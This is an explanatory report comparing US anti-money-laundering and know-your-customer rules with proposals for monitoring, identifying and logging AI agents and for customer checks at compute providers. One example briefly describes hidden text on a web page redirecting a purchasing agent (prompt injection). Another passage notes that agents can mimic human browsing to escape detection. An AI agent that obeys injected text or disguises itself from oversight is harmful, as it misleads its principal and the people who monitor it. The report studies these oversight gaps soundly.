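# Anti-money-laundering and know-your-customer rules as precedents for AI agent visibility

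## How the financial rules work and what agent visibility proposals ask for

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks and other financial firms to help the state detect and prevent the disguising of criminal money. In the United States they date from 1970. A bank has to establish who its customers are and what risk each one poses, a duty called "know your customer" (KYC). It also has to keep records of transactions, tell the government about large cash transactions, and report activity that looks criminal. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects these reports, divides laundering into three steps in its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. Placement brings the money into the financial system, layering moves it around until it is hard to trace, and integration puts it through further transactions until it looks clean.

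More recently, researchers have proposed comparable duties for the companies behind AI agents. These agents are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as making purchases or calling software, with little human supervision. The proposed duties aim to provide "visibility", which means information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how.

Financial rules and agent visibility proposals address the same problem, which is that a government wants to know about activity that only private intermediaries can see. A bank teller can see a customer pay in a bag of cash, and an airline can see an agent book a plane ticket, but no official sees either. The deployer, the organisation that runs the agent and offers it to users, can also see everything that goes into the agent and comes out of it. Financial rules require banks to check customers, keep records, monitor transactions and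 report suspicious activity, and banks risk a fine if they do this badly.

### One cash deposit, from the counter to the investigator

Suppose a restaurant employee walks into a bank branch and deposits $12,000 in cash into the restaurant's account. When the restaurant opened the account, the bank had to identify it and ask who its beneficial owners were, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the business. Now the bank has to identify the employee as well. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* sets out the rule for US bank examiners. (FFIEC is the council through which federal bank regulators agree on common standards, and BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 law underlying the system.) The teller must verify the employee's name and address from a document such as a driving licence and write the licence number on the bank's report of the deposit.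 Writing "known customer" does not satisfy the rule. Because the employee is acting for the restaurant, the teller must also record the restaurant's identity, account number and taxpayer number.

Because the sum is above 10,000 dollars, the bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) with FinCEN within 15 calendar days and keep a copy for five years. The amount alone triggers the report, even if nobody at the bank suspects anything. Two deposits of 6,000 dollars at different branches on the same day would also trigger it, because the bank must add up all the cash it knows is coming in for one person during a business day. Spreading the money over several days or several banks to avoid the report is called "structuring". It is illegal at any amount, and a bank that suspects it must report it to FinCEN.

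Some customers are exempt from CTRs. The FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, lists them in its manual *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025). They include government departments, companies on the main stock exchanges and certain established businesses that often handle large sums of cash. The exemptions reduce banks' paperwork and make the remaining reports easier to use.

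Much of what the bank knows about the restaurant stays in the bank's own files and never goes to the government. According to the FDIC, those files must be complete enough for someone to reconstruct the transactions and activity in a customer's account. Banks must therefore record more than they have to report. For example, a bank must keep a record of every funds transfer of $3,000 or more, though most such transfers trigger no report.

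The deposit also passes through the bank's monitoring. In a small bank, this may mean an employee who reads a daily list of cash transactions. Large banks typically run software that applies many rules. FFIEC's sample filters include one for cash transactions between 7,000 and 10,000 dollars and another for runs of deposits of around 3,000 dollars that add up to 30,000 within about fifteen days. More elaborate systems compare an account with its own history or with similar customers, so a restaurant that banks far more cash than other restaurants would stand out. A badly chosen filter is easy to evade. One that flags only daily cash above 10,000 dollars will miss most structuring, because people who structure keep their deposits just under that line.

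When the software raises an alert, staff compare the activity with what they know about the customer and decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the confidential report that a financial firm makes when it suspects a crime. Under the main test, a bank must report transactions that total 5,000 dollars or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money or are meant to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or if they have no apparent lawful purpose and it can find no reasonable explanation. Federal law protects the bank from civil suits over what it reports. FFIEC concedes that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, and directs examiners to look mainly at whether the bank's procedures are sound.

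CTRs and SARs go into a central repository, which took in almost 28 million filings in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026). FinCEN is the American "financial intelligence unit", the government office that receives and analyses such reports, and it passes information to law enforcement agencies and to its counterparts abroad. A detective investigating the restaurant's owner could find the report on the 12,000 dollars in the repository, alongside reports from banks that don't know about one another's suspicions. In a speech as FinCEN's director, James Freis said that it also gives investigators the contact details of people in other agencies who are running similar searches.

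A bank that finds it has missed some CTRs can usually file them late, but wilful violations can lead to large fines. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, a securities broker, 125 million dollars for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. The firm had already paid 14.5 million in an earlier case. In July, New York's financial regulator announced a 50 million dollar penalty against Swedbank, a Swedish bank with a New York branch, for withholding information from the regulator rather than for its laundering controls as such.

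### How the regime grew

Congress built this sequence in stages. It passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 in response to what FinCEN calls "large currency deposits of illicit profits". The act introduced the report on cash above 10,000 dollars and the duties to keep records and to identify people who carry out transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. Congress did not make laundering itself a federal crime until 1986, when it also banned structuring.

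The Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992 required suspicious activity reports, which replaced an older form for referring crimes to the authorities, and let the Treasury set minimum standards for a bank's internal AML programme. FinCEN (2026), in the background to a proposed rule, lists the "four pillars" of such a programme: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training, and an independent audit. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, made these programmes mandatory for financial institutions and required formal procedures for identifying customers.

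The latest overhaul is the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which Congress passed on 1 January 2021. It required the Treasury to publish national priorities and build them into the programme rules. It also contained the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their beneficial owners to the federal government (separate from what banks ask their own customers). In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from this reporting duty, so that part of the law has largely lapsed. The reform of bank programmes was still a proposal in late October 2026, when Morrison Foerster described the regulators' plan to concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures.

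International standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the United States helped found, which also reviews how well its members meet them. In its 2016 review of the United States, FATF called the lack of timely information on beneficial owners a fundamental gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, this sort of pressure helped bring about the 2020 Act.

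Lawmakers introduced the financial rules in stages, starting with cash reports, then adding reports of suspicious activity 22 years later and compulsory programmes nine years after that. They saw each requirement at work before adding the next. The proposals for AI agents put forward identification, monitoring and record-keeping together, with much less experience to draw on.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

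In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) worry about AI agents acting without a human in the loop. An agent can take several consequential steps before anyone notices, and it can carry out tasks that its user lacks the expertise to do or check. It may also start further agents, and researchers lack methods for telling when it has done so. Tests before release are not enough, because deployers and users later connect the system to new tools. The paper therefore assesses three kinds of measure for agents already in use.

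An **agent identifier** is a mark or credential that shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another company's software. Someone has to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies the particular agent or only shows that one took part. An identifier can also link to an "agent card", a file on the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who hears that an agent is running a financial scam. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can find the matching card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

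**Real-time monitoring** uses software to check an agent's activity as it happens and flag or block what looks wrong. It works best for clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools or a cap on usage. It could also flag signs that an agent has gained a lot of influence, such as a transaction above a set amount, heavy use of computing power or a large number of sub-agents. The deployer might then pause the agent until the user confirms the action. Chan and colleagues themselves cite the example of banks, which monitor transactions and temporarily suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Some problems, such as price collusion, are visible only across many agents, and a monitor would need identifiers to work out which agents had dealt with one another. Monitoring doesn't require storing the activity. A filter can delete a harmful message without keeping the conversation, and some cloud providers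 already offered language models to business customers on roughly those terms.

An **activity log** is a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions. Its main use is to help investigators trace harm after an incident to an agent and to its user's choices. The log may hold a summary, a sample or a full record of what the agent did. Deciding how long to keep it is hard because an agent's effects may appear long after it has stopped running. Its user may meanwhile have started another agent with the same instructions and memory, so investigators may need old logs from several agents to follow one chain of events.

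Deployers would hold most of this information, because they run the agents and already see the inputs and outputs. The provider of a tool or service, such as a booking site, would have a record only of its own dealings with the agent. Governments would get even less. Chan and colleagues want everyone other than deployers to have the least access that serves a legitimate purpose, which would often mean summary statistics. Access to identifiable records on a particular user would require a compelling need, the approval of an independent adjudicator, or both. But they accept that regulators may need identifiable records of high-risk or high-volume activity, and cite large-trader reporting, under which the US futures regulator collects personal details of traders with positions above a certain size so that it can combine data from their accounts and brokers.

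The paper calls for more study of the measures and the damage they could do, rather than immediate adoption by governments. Privacy is the obvious concern, because if people hand much of their lives over to agents, a record of what the agents did is close to a record of what the people did. Chan and colleagues also fear that a few certified deployers could gain great power over everyone else. They suggest trying the measures as voluntary standards first, to gain experience before they are written into law.

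In 2026, companies largely decide for themselves how to log and monitor agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) still presents "know your agent", a check on who stands behind an agent and what it may do, as a framework for firms to adopt, and says a practical governance model should begin with it.

### The legal case for visibility

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) makes a legal argument for the same measures. People who delegate work usually know less about how it is going than those doing it. Economists call this information asymmetry, and the law of agency has dealt with it for centuries. The usual remedies are incentives, supervision and penalties, and Kolt finds all three poorly suited to AI agents. Fines and prison terms do not deter software that does not value money or freedom. Human supervisors cannot keep up with the speed and scale at which agents work. Other AI agents could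 supervise them, but those can have the same faults as the agents they watch.

Kolt would instead build on visibility and on liability for the companies involved. Visibility helps people find problems, intervene, and judge whether a given form of governance works. It also helps establish who caused a harm, and a court can hardly assign liability without knowing that. Kolt sees one advantage over human agents in that a developer can design an AI agent to keep a detailed record of its own activity. The obstacles are that researchers still understand little of how the underlying models work, and outsiders know little about what the leading companies build. Kolt favorably mentions identifiers, real-time surveillance and logging, but this is hardly independent support because Kolt co-wrote the 2024 paper. Both works rely on arguments from principle and comparisons with other fields, and neither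 reports a trial of the measures.

If punishment cannot reach an AI agent, it has to fall on a person or a company, and Kolt would choose based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. A bank is in a comparable position when criminal money passes through its accounts. It did not commit the crime, but it was well placed to notice and has the resources to pay.

### The duties side by side

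Chan and colleagues use finance briefly to illustrate individual points, and Kolt argues mainly from agency law and economics. Neither examines the AML duties one by one, so several of the pairings below are based only on similarities between the tasks.

| Duty in finance | Counterpart for AI agents | Does a source draw the parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| Establish who the customer is (KYC) | Services in high-risk fields ask for proof of human identity | Yes: Chan and colleagues cite KYC |
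| Record both the person at the counter and the party that person acts for | Agent identifier, with an agent card that names the user and the deployer | No |
| Keep records that allow someone to reconstruct an account's activity | Activity logs at deployers and service providers | In part: Chan and colleagues cite record-keeping rules for brokers and lenders as examples of logging |
| Monitor accounts and look into alerts | Real-time monitoring, with a pause until the user approves | Yes: Chan and colleagues cite banks that suspend accounts on suspected fraud |
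| Report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars (CTR) | Flag agent transactions above a set amount; give regulators identifiable records of high-volume activity | In part: Chan and colleagues cite large-trader reporting, not CTRs |
| Report suspected crime (SAR) | Deployer informs the authorities about flagged behaviour | No: Chan and colleagues raise the possibility without mentioning SARs |
| Send reports to one financial intelligence unit | No single office; a regulator would approach deployers case by case | No |
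| Pay penalties for failure | Services turn away agents without identifiers; compliance counts in a user's favour when a court decides liability | No: the comparisons in Chan and colleagues are with health privacy and cybersecurity |

Comparing the restaurant's employee to an AI agent is an inference, but it helps with a known difficulty. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, argues that KYC and AML frameworks assume human account holders, which leaves it unclear who the "customer" is when an agent controls an account and transacts independently. This slightly overstates the rules' limits, since companies hold bank accounts and the cash rule already covers people who act for someone else by requiring the bank to record both. But the cash rule does not anticipate that whoever makes the transaction may have no driving licence and no legal existence.

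The thresholds are harder to carry over to agents. The $10,000 cash threshold is crude, but every teller can apply it. Chan and colleagues list money, computing power, the number of sub-agents and the number of physical systems an agent controls at once as possible signs that an agent deserves attention, but they don't set levels for any of them. Deployers would also miss some agents, because people can download a model and run it themselves. For those cases, Chan and colleagues suggest relying on the companies that rent out computing power and the services that agents need to use.

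The largest difference may be where the records end up. Banks send CTRs and SARs to FinCEN without waiting for a request, and FinCEN collects reports from thousands of institutions in one database. The three visibility measures mostly leave the information with the company that collected it, so they resemble a bank's duty to keep records much more than its duty to report. This is deliberate and protects privacy. A regulator who has a suspicious agent's identifier would know which deployer to ask, but one looking for a pattern across the agents of twenty deployers would have to ask all twenty.

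## Identifying customers and identifying agents

An agent identifier is only as informative as the identity check behind it. If anyone can register an agent under an invented company name, a regulator who traces the identifier will find only that name. Banks have detailed rules for checking new customers, and researchers have tested how well firms carry out such checks by posing as dubious customers.

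### What a bank asks a new customer

When the restaurant in the earlier example opened its account, the bank had to follow *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a rule in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, as well as a date of birth if the customer is a person. The address must be physical, though someone without a street address can give that of a relative or another contact. Americans must give a taxpayer number, but foreigners may instead give the number of a passport or similar government document.

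Next the bank has to check what the customer told it, using documents, other methods or both. A person might show a driving licence or passport, and a company its articles of incorporation or business licence. Other methods include comparing the customer's answers with a credit agency's records or a public database, and asking other banks for references. Banks need these methods when a customer opens an account without coming in or brings a document that the staff do not recognise. The bank must also check whether the customer is on the government's lists of suspected terrorists.

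The bank has to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity within a reasonable time after the account opens, so a customer may be moving money before the check is complete. The bank's written procedures should cover when to close the account and when to file a suspicious activity report if the check fails.

A company's papers show that it exists, but not necessarily who is behind it. When a bank cannot verify a company in the ordinary way and considers the account risky, it must look at the people with authority over the account, such as those who can sign for it.

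The bank must keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, but it has to keep its notes on how it verified them for only five years after making them. If the restaurant banks there for twenty years, its name and address will stay on file for twenty-five, but the bank could discard its record of which document it relied on after five.

### Finding the beneficial owner

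For most of the regime's history, US banks did not have to find out who owned their company customers. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) called this a weakness that let criminals and corrupt officials use the financial system anonymously, and required banks to ask who the owners were.

The resulting rule, eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, has two tests. Under the ownership test, the bank must identify everyone who directly or indirectly owns 25 per cent or more of the company. Under the control test, it must identify one person with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive. FFIEC concludes that every company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners. If one person owns 60 per cent of a restaurant and two others own 20 per cent each, the bank identifies the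 majority owner and the manager. If five people own 20 per cent each, nobody meets the ownership test and the bank identifies only the manager.

The rule exempts some customers, including companies listed on the stock market, regulated banks and state-supervised insurers. Non-profit corporations have to name only the person in control. If a trust owns a quarter of a company, the bank identifies the trustee, who may not be the person who benefits from the trust.

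The bank learns who the owners are from the person who opens the account, who fills in a form and certifies that the answers are correct to the best of their knowledge. The bank must then verify each named person's identity, and it can use a photocopy of a passport to do so. But it may accept the customer's word that these people are the owners, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on it. A bank can therefore establish that Anna Berg exists and holds a valid passport without establishing that she owns the restaurant. If she holds the shares for somebody else and doesn't say so, the bank can follow the rule fully and still record the wrong owner.

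### Researchers who posed as customers

It is hard to judge from the rules or from court cases how often firms carry out such checks. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this directly by writing to corporate service providers, the firms that form companies for clients and file the paperwork, and asking for anonymous shell companies. A shell company has a legal identity but no staff or products. Most serve lawful purposes, such as holding assets. But they cost only a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and a criminal can hide behind one if nobody recorded who bought it.

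More than 180 countries have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which require that authorities can find a company's real owner. Findley and colleagues argue that in practice this depends on the service providers, because police powers stop at the border and they knew of only one government company registry, Jersey's, that held information on beneficial owners.

The researchers used web searches to find 3,773 providers in 182 countries, almost half of them in the United States. They sent these providers 7,466 emails from 21 fictitious consultants, who all wanted to set up a company to limit liability, reduce taxes and keep business confidential. Other details varied at random. Some consultants looked harmless and served as the comparison group. Others came from countries with high corruption and worked in government procurement, or had possible links to terrorism.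 Further versions cited the international rules, mentioned penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra if the provider ignored them. The researchers recorded whether each provider offered a company and which identity documents it wanted, with notarised copies as the standard.

Of the replies, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for no identity document at all. These figures exclude providers that ignored the email, and some providers might have asked for documents later, before completing a sale. Even so, a customer who can write to thousands of firms needs to find only one that does not ask for identification.

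Under the "risk-based approach", a firm should look harder at a riskier customer, but the providers did not consistently do this. They were less likely to reply to the consultants with a corruption profile than to harmless customers, and those that did reply were less likely to demand certified documents. They were more careful about possible terrorists in that fewer replied and fewer offered an anonymous company, but they also asked for identity documents less often. One provider offered such a customer anonymous incorporation for an extra 25 dollars. Many firms seem to have dealt with risk by not answering, and those willing to answer seem to have been the less careful ones.

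Telling providers about the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. When the email offered them money to break the rules, the share that demanded certified documents fell sharply. Providers in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Several countries that regulate providers had near-perfect compliance, while the United States did not license them at all. This suggests that licensing and inspection work better than a rule alone, but the evidence is weaker than for the effect of the emails, because the researchers could assign emails at random but not national laws.

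The researchers later turned to banks. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) describe how they formed real shell companies and used them to ask all the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. They used a dozen companies, according to their *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* Some posed a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, others suggested tax evasion, and the rest looked harmless. In *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported the team's finding that banks and other financial firms still accepted customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime. The researchers also repeated their earlier test of company providers in 2020 and 2021, bringing the total across both rounds to more than 12,000 requests (Findley,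 Haberly and colleagues, 2022).

The same method would suit AI agents. Researchers could send agents with missing, expired or suspicious identifiers to online shops and count how many shops serve them. They could also give deployers a false company name and ask for an agent. Surveying deployers' written policies would be cheaper, but a similar survey would have missed most of what *Global Shell Games* found.

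### The American ownership database and its end

The Corporate Transparency Act's duty to report owners to the government applied to American companies for little more than a year, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) recounts. FinCEN issued the detailed rule in 2022, and companies began reporting on 1 January 2024. They had to give the name, birth date, address and an identification number of everyone who owned at least 25 per cent or exercised substantial control. About 32.5 million companies and other entities fell under the rule, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

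Two federal courts in Texas suspended the duty in December 2024 and January 2025. It took effect again on 18 February 2025, but less than two weeks later the Treasury announced that it would not enforce penalties against American companies. An interim rule that March exempted about 99 per cent of the entities covered, and FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report, but only their non-American owners. The courts did not force the government to make this exemption. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that the act was within Congress's powers and did not, on its face, breach the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. A request for Supreme Court review was still pending in August 2026.

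Law enforcement had little time to use the database. FinCEN ran a pilot that gave access to six federal agencies, starting with a group that included the FBI and the Secret Service. Their monthly searches rose from June to September 2024, fell sharply in October and stayed mostly low until March 2026. FinCEN attributed the decline to the lawsuits, changes in the programme and the exemption. Those reasons can explain why searches stayed low, but the fall began two months before the first Texas order. Most existing companies had until January 2025 to report, so investigators who searched in October were using an incomplete database. Three of the six agencies have since left the pilot. The law allowed banks to consult the database with a customer's consent, but by spring 2026 FinCEN had reached an agreement with only one other agency, an office within the Treasury.

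In March 2026 the database held about 16.4 million reports, of which about 15,000 came from foreign companies. FinCEN has announced that it will delete what Americans reported. Millions of firms therefore filed reports for a database that the government will largely erase, and this short trial does not show how useful a complete database would have been to investigators.

FinCEN's controls on searches are worth copying. The system records who searched, when, and why. Since May 2025, FinCEN staff have checked a monthly sample of searches for weak justifications, searches that do not match the stated reason, and excessive use. They had reported no problems by March 2026, though they had few searches to review. A similar log of searches of agent records would let an auditor check whether officials respect the access limits that Chan and colleagues want.

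Banks must still ask their own customers about ownership, but less often than before. They used to have to identify a company's owners every time it opened an account. Since February 2026 they have had to do so only when the company opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on earlier information, and when their own risk procedures call for it. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule, as WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains. The law firm welcomes the change because asking a customer the same questions again yields little.

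Two other parts of the proposal follow an executive order on immigration and financial risk. One would confirm that banks may ask about beneficial owners' immigration status and permission to work if other risk factors justify it. The other would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number, which could shut out some owners who don't have one. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. WilmerHale advises banks to proceed carefully, because Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine why they collected the information and whether it helped immigration enforcement. Deployers that collect information on agents' users could face similar pressure, because once a company holds verified identities, a government can ask for more details or put them to a new use.

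### What an agent identifier has to cover

A customer's identity answers most of what a bank needs to know when it opens a personal account. An agent raises more questions, because the company that runs it, the person who gave it a task and the person who pays may all be different. The agent card that Chan and colleagues propose would hold much of this. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* goes further and divides "know your agent" (KYA) into five checks, each with its own evidence:

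- **Identity:** who operates the agent, and which legal person ultimately stands behind it. The evidence would be a lasting identifier and a record of the operator.
- **Capability:** which tasks the agent can perform, with which model and tools.
- **Authority:** what the agent may do, shown by its instructions, spending limits and list of approved trading partners.
- **Provenance:** how a particular action came about, traced through the user's instruction, the data and the tools involved.
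- **Recourse:** who can pause the agent, withdraw its authority or put right what it did.

Bank identification rules mostly cover the first of these. Provenance depends on activity logs, which a shop cannot inspect when an agent arrives. The evidence for the others can change within a day.

The paper stresses the distinction between capability and authority. An agent may be able to place trades or sign payments without having permission to do so for a given client or product. Similarly, a shop that reads "can make purchases" on an agent card learns what the software can do, but not whether this customer allowed this agent to spend this amount.

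Showing who authorised an agent requires a link between the agent and its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Tobin South and colleagues proposed one in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their scheme builds on methods that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar without getting their password. One digital credential identifies the user and another describes the agent. The user signs a third, which links the two and states what the agent may do and under which conditions. A service that receives these credentials can check the signatures and refuse a request that exceeds the permission. It can also distinguish an agent that has a user's permission from one that only runs the same software.

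Someone also has to be able to withdraw an agent's permission to act. The user can cancel the task, the deployer can shut down the software, and the payment company can block the agent's spending. The deployer may notice before the user does that the agent is misbehaving. If the agent's identifier names only one of these parties, a shop has nobody else to call when that party does not answer.

### What is in use

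Several of these functions exist in software for agent payments. *SoK* assessed how far the main schemes had got by early 2026.

| Scheme | What it is for | Status in early 2026, according to *SoK* |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo | One-off and pay-as-you-go payments by software | Live, and the most mature of the group |
| x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase | Payment as part of an ordinary web request | In early use, not yet a formal standard |
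| Agent Commerce Protocol | Agreements between agents, with the money held until an evaluator approves the work | Live on one platform, Virtuals |
| ERC-8004 | Agent identity, spending limits and withdrawal of authority on the Ethereum blockchain | Draft, with limited use |
| OKX Agent Payments Protocol | Negotiation, payment and disputes between agents | Newly announced, with dispute handling still to come |
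| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Agreeing on and authenticating payments by agents | Research proposal without a widely adopted version |

The two most widely usable schemes handle payments, while the one most concerned with an agent's identity was still a draft. *SoK* cites an unaudited figure of over 3 million dollars in transactions that agents on the Virtuals platform have already made with each other without any escrow or verification. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard, which can reach far more shops, each announced a scheme to let merchants recognise shopping agents.

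Registering an agent does not show that it is active. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that many entries in ERC-8004-style registries were placeholders rather than active agents. It also cites Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who found many registrations but little real operation behind them. Company formation has the same weakness. If an identity costs little and nobody checks the applicant, a long register can contain little information. A fraudster whose agent gets a bad reputation could also abandon its identity and register another.

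### An agent that buys goods for a shell company

Suppose a shell company called Larch Trading has a manager, Paul Doyle, and five shareholders with 20 per cent each. All five hold their shares for a sixth person, who is the real owner and should appear on the bank's form. Doyle leaves that person out. The bank has no reason to doubt the form, so it records Doyle as the person in control, verifies his passport and opens the account.

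Larch now hires a purchasing agent from a deployer. Doyle authorises the agent to spend up to 50,000 dollars on drone motors until six in the evening. The agent finds a wholesaler, orders motors for 38,000 dollars and presents a credential signed by the deployer. The credential lists the deployer, the agent, Larch, the spending limit and the deadline.

The wholesaler checks the signature and finds it valid. If the deployer has kept its signing key safe, the wholesaler now knows that the deployer issued the credential and recorded Larch as the principal, that nobody has altered the credential since, and that the order is within the limit. It also knows whom to contact if the agent starts to order the same motors every few seconds. These are advantages over dealing with an anonymous program that fills in a web form.

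But the wholesaler does not know who owns Larch, and even a full KYA check might not reveal it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* asks which legal person ultimately stands behind the agent, and a company is a legal person, so "Larch Trading" is a correct answer. To identify a human being, the deployer would also have to ask who Larch's beneficial owners are, and Doyle could give the same false answer that he gave the bank. The abolished company database would not necessarily have helped either, since Larch would have filled in that report too.

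The credential is also valid whatever the order is for. Larch may want the motors for farm drones or for a buyer under sanctions. The wholesaler also cannot tell whether the agent followed Doyle's wishes. A malicious web page may have used hidden text to change what the agent was looking for, an attack called prompt injection. A spending cap would block an order for 60,000 dollars, but not a 38,000 dollar order for the wrong goods.

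If the motors later turn up in a weapon, an investigator can trace them from the wholesaler to the deployer, and from there to Larch, its bank and Doyle. The agent's identifier speeds up the first part of the search and adds a record of the permission under which the agent acted. Once the investigator reaches Doyle, older methods are still needed, such as questioning him or following the money. In an ordinary sale, the wholesaler would have had Larch's name on the invoice anyway. The identifier therefore adds most where several agents act for one company or where a software error affected the purchase, and least where the company itself hides who is behind the purchase.

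It would be wasteful for every shop to investigate every agent's owner. Shops could instead rely on deployers' checks, much as a bank may rely on another financial institution's identification of a shared customer. The bank's reliance must be reasonable, and the other institution must have a federal regulator and an anti-money-laundering programme, sign a contract, and certify every year that it is doing the work. The comparison is an inference, and its weak point is that deployers may not be supervised. A shop that relies on an unsupervised deployer is trusting a check that nobody inspects, and *Global Shell Games* shows how such checks by company providers can fail. Any checks by cloud and model companies on their own customers would also need supervision.

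### Authority can change within the hour

Doyle's name and date of birth will be the same next year, and Larch will probably still be the same company, but the agent's authority could change or end within hours. Doyle may lower the limit to 10,000 dollars, remove the wholesaler from the list of approved suppliers, or cancel the task because the motors have arrived from somewhere else. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* adds that one account may host several agents with different permissions, and that one agent may act for different principals. In those cases, identifying the account or the agent is not enough to determine what the agent is allowed to do in a particular transaction.

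Bank identification is moving towards fewer checks, which makes sense for facts that change slowly, but an agent's permission needs to be checked when it is used. The shop could ask the credential's issuer whether it is still valid, much as a card terminal checks with the bank before accepting a payment. This catches a withdrawal immediately, but it fails when the issuer is offline, and it shows the issuer where every agent is shopping. The issuer could instead provide credentials that expire quickly, but if they last an hour and Doyle withdraws the permission after ten minutes, the agent can keep buying for another fifty.

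*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes placing firm limits as close as possible to the wallet, the software that holds an agent's money or its power to pay. The limits include spending caps, time windows, approved recipients and a way to revoke permission, and they would hold even if the agent malfunctioned. Looser instructions, such as "buy from a reputable supplier", need interpretation and would remain with the deployer's software or a person. A small payment to an approved supplier could then go through automatically, while an unusual amount or a new supplier would require a human decision.

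Because an agent's authority can change, a deployer also has to store records of its past authority. An investigator looking into an order placed at 3 p.m. needs to know what the agent was allowed to do then, and its current card may show something else. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* therefore lists the version of the policy in force as part of the evidence for authority. A software change, such as a new model, may also make an agent riskier while its spending limits stay the same, so a deployer that verified an agent in January may be running quite different software under the same identifier in June.

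### Agents that use a person's own browser

All of this assumes that the agent presents an identifier. An agent that works inside a user's own browser may have no reason to. If the user has already signed in to an online shop, the agent's requests come from the user's computer and carry the user's login, so they look like the user's own. The shop could look for signs such as unusually fast or regular clicks, but an agent can be programmed to slow down, and some people who rely on accessibility software also browse in unusual ways.

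A bank teller can tell who is acting for a customer more easily than an online shop can, because the teller can see the person at the counter and ask whom that person represents. If an AI agent uses the customer's login, the shop may know exactly who the customer is without knowing that an agent is making the decisions.

The browser or the agent could announce itself, and some developers will want this because a recognised agent may get better service or fewer blocked requests. A rule could require it of companies that sell such agents. Shops could not enforce the rule by turning away agents without identifiers, as Chan and colleagues suggest for other cases, because an agent that does not announce itself looks like a person. They could require the user to confirm each risky action, for example with a fingerprint on their phone. This would show that the user approved a large purchase, but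 not whether the user or an agent had chosen it.

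## Identity checks at cloud and model providers, and the agents they miss

A shop may not notice an agent that uses its owner's login, but the agent still runs on somebody's computers and relies on somebody's model. The companies that supply these could check who their customers are. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes two versions, in which cloud companies check the AI developers who rent their machines and AI companies check the people who use their models. The US government has tried to require the first kind of check, while AI companies have introduced the second voluntarily.

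### Customer checks for computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is the most direct proposal for extending KYC from banking to AI. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting. The paper opposes a complete ban on such rentals. American firms could lose business, and rented chips are easier to control than exported ones because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip.

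Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to customers who use a very large amount of computing power, or "compute". They suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute.

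A provider can measure a customer's compute use without looking at the customer's data. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, and multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the total calculations. If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a customer with 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second would reach it on day 58. Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent, which this customer would reach after about 29 and 46 days. If the provider had not finished its checks by day 58, it would have to end the customer's access.

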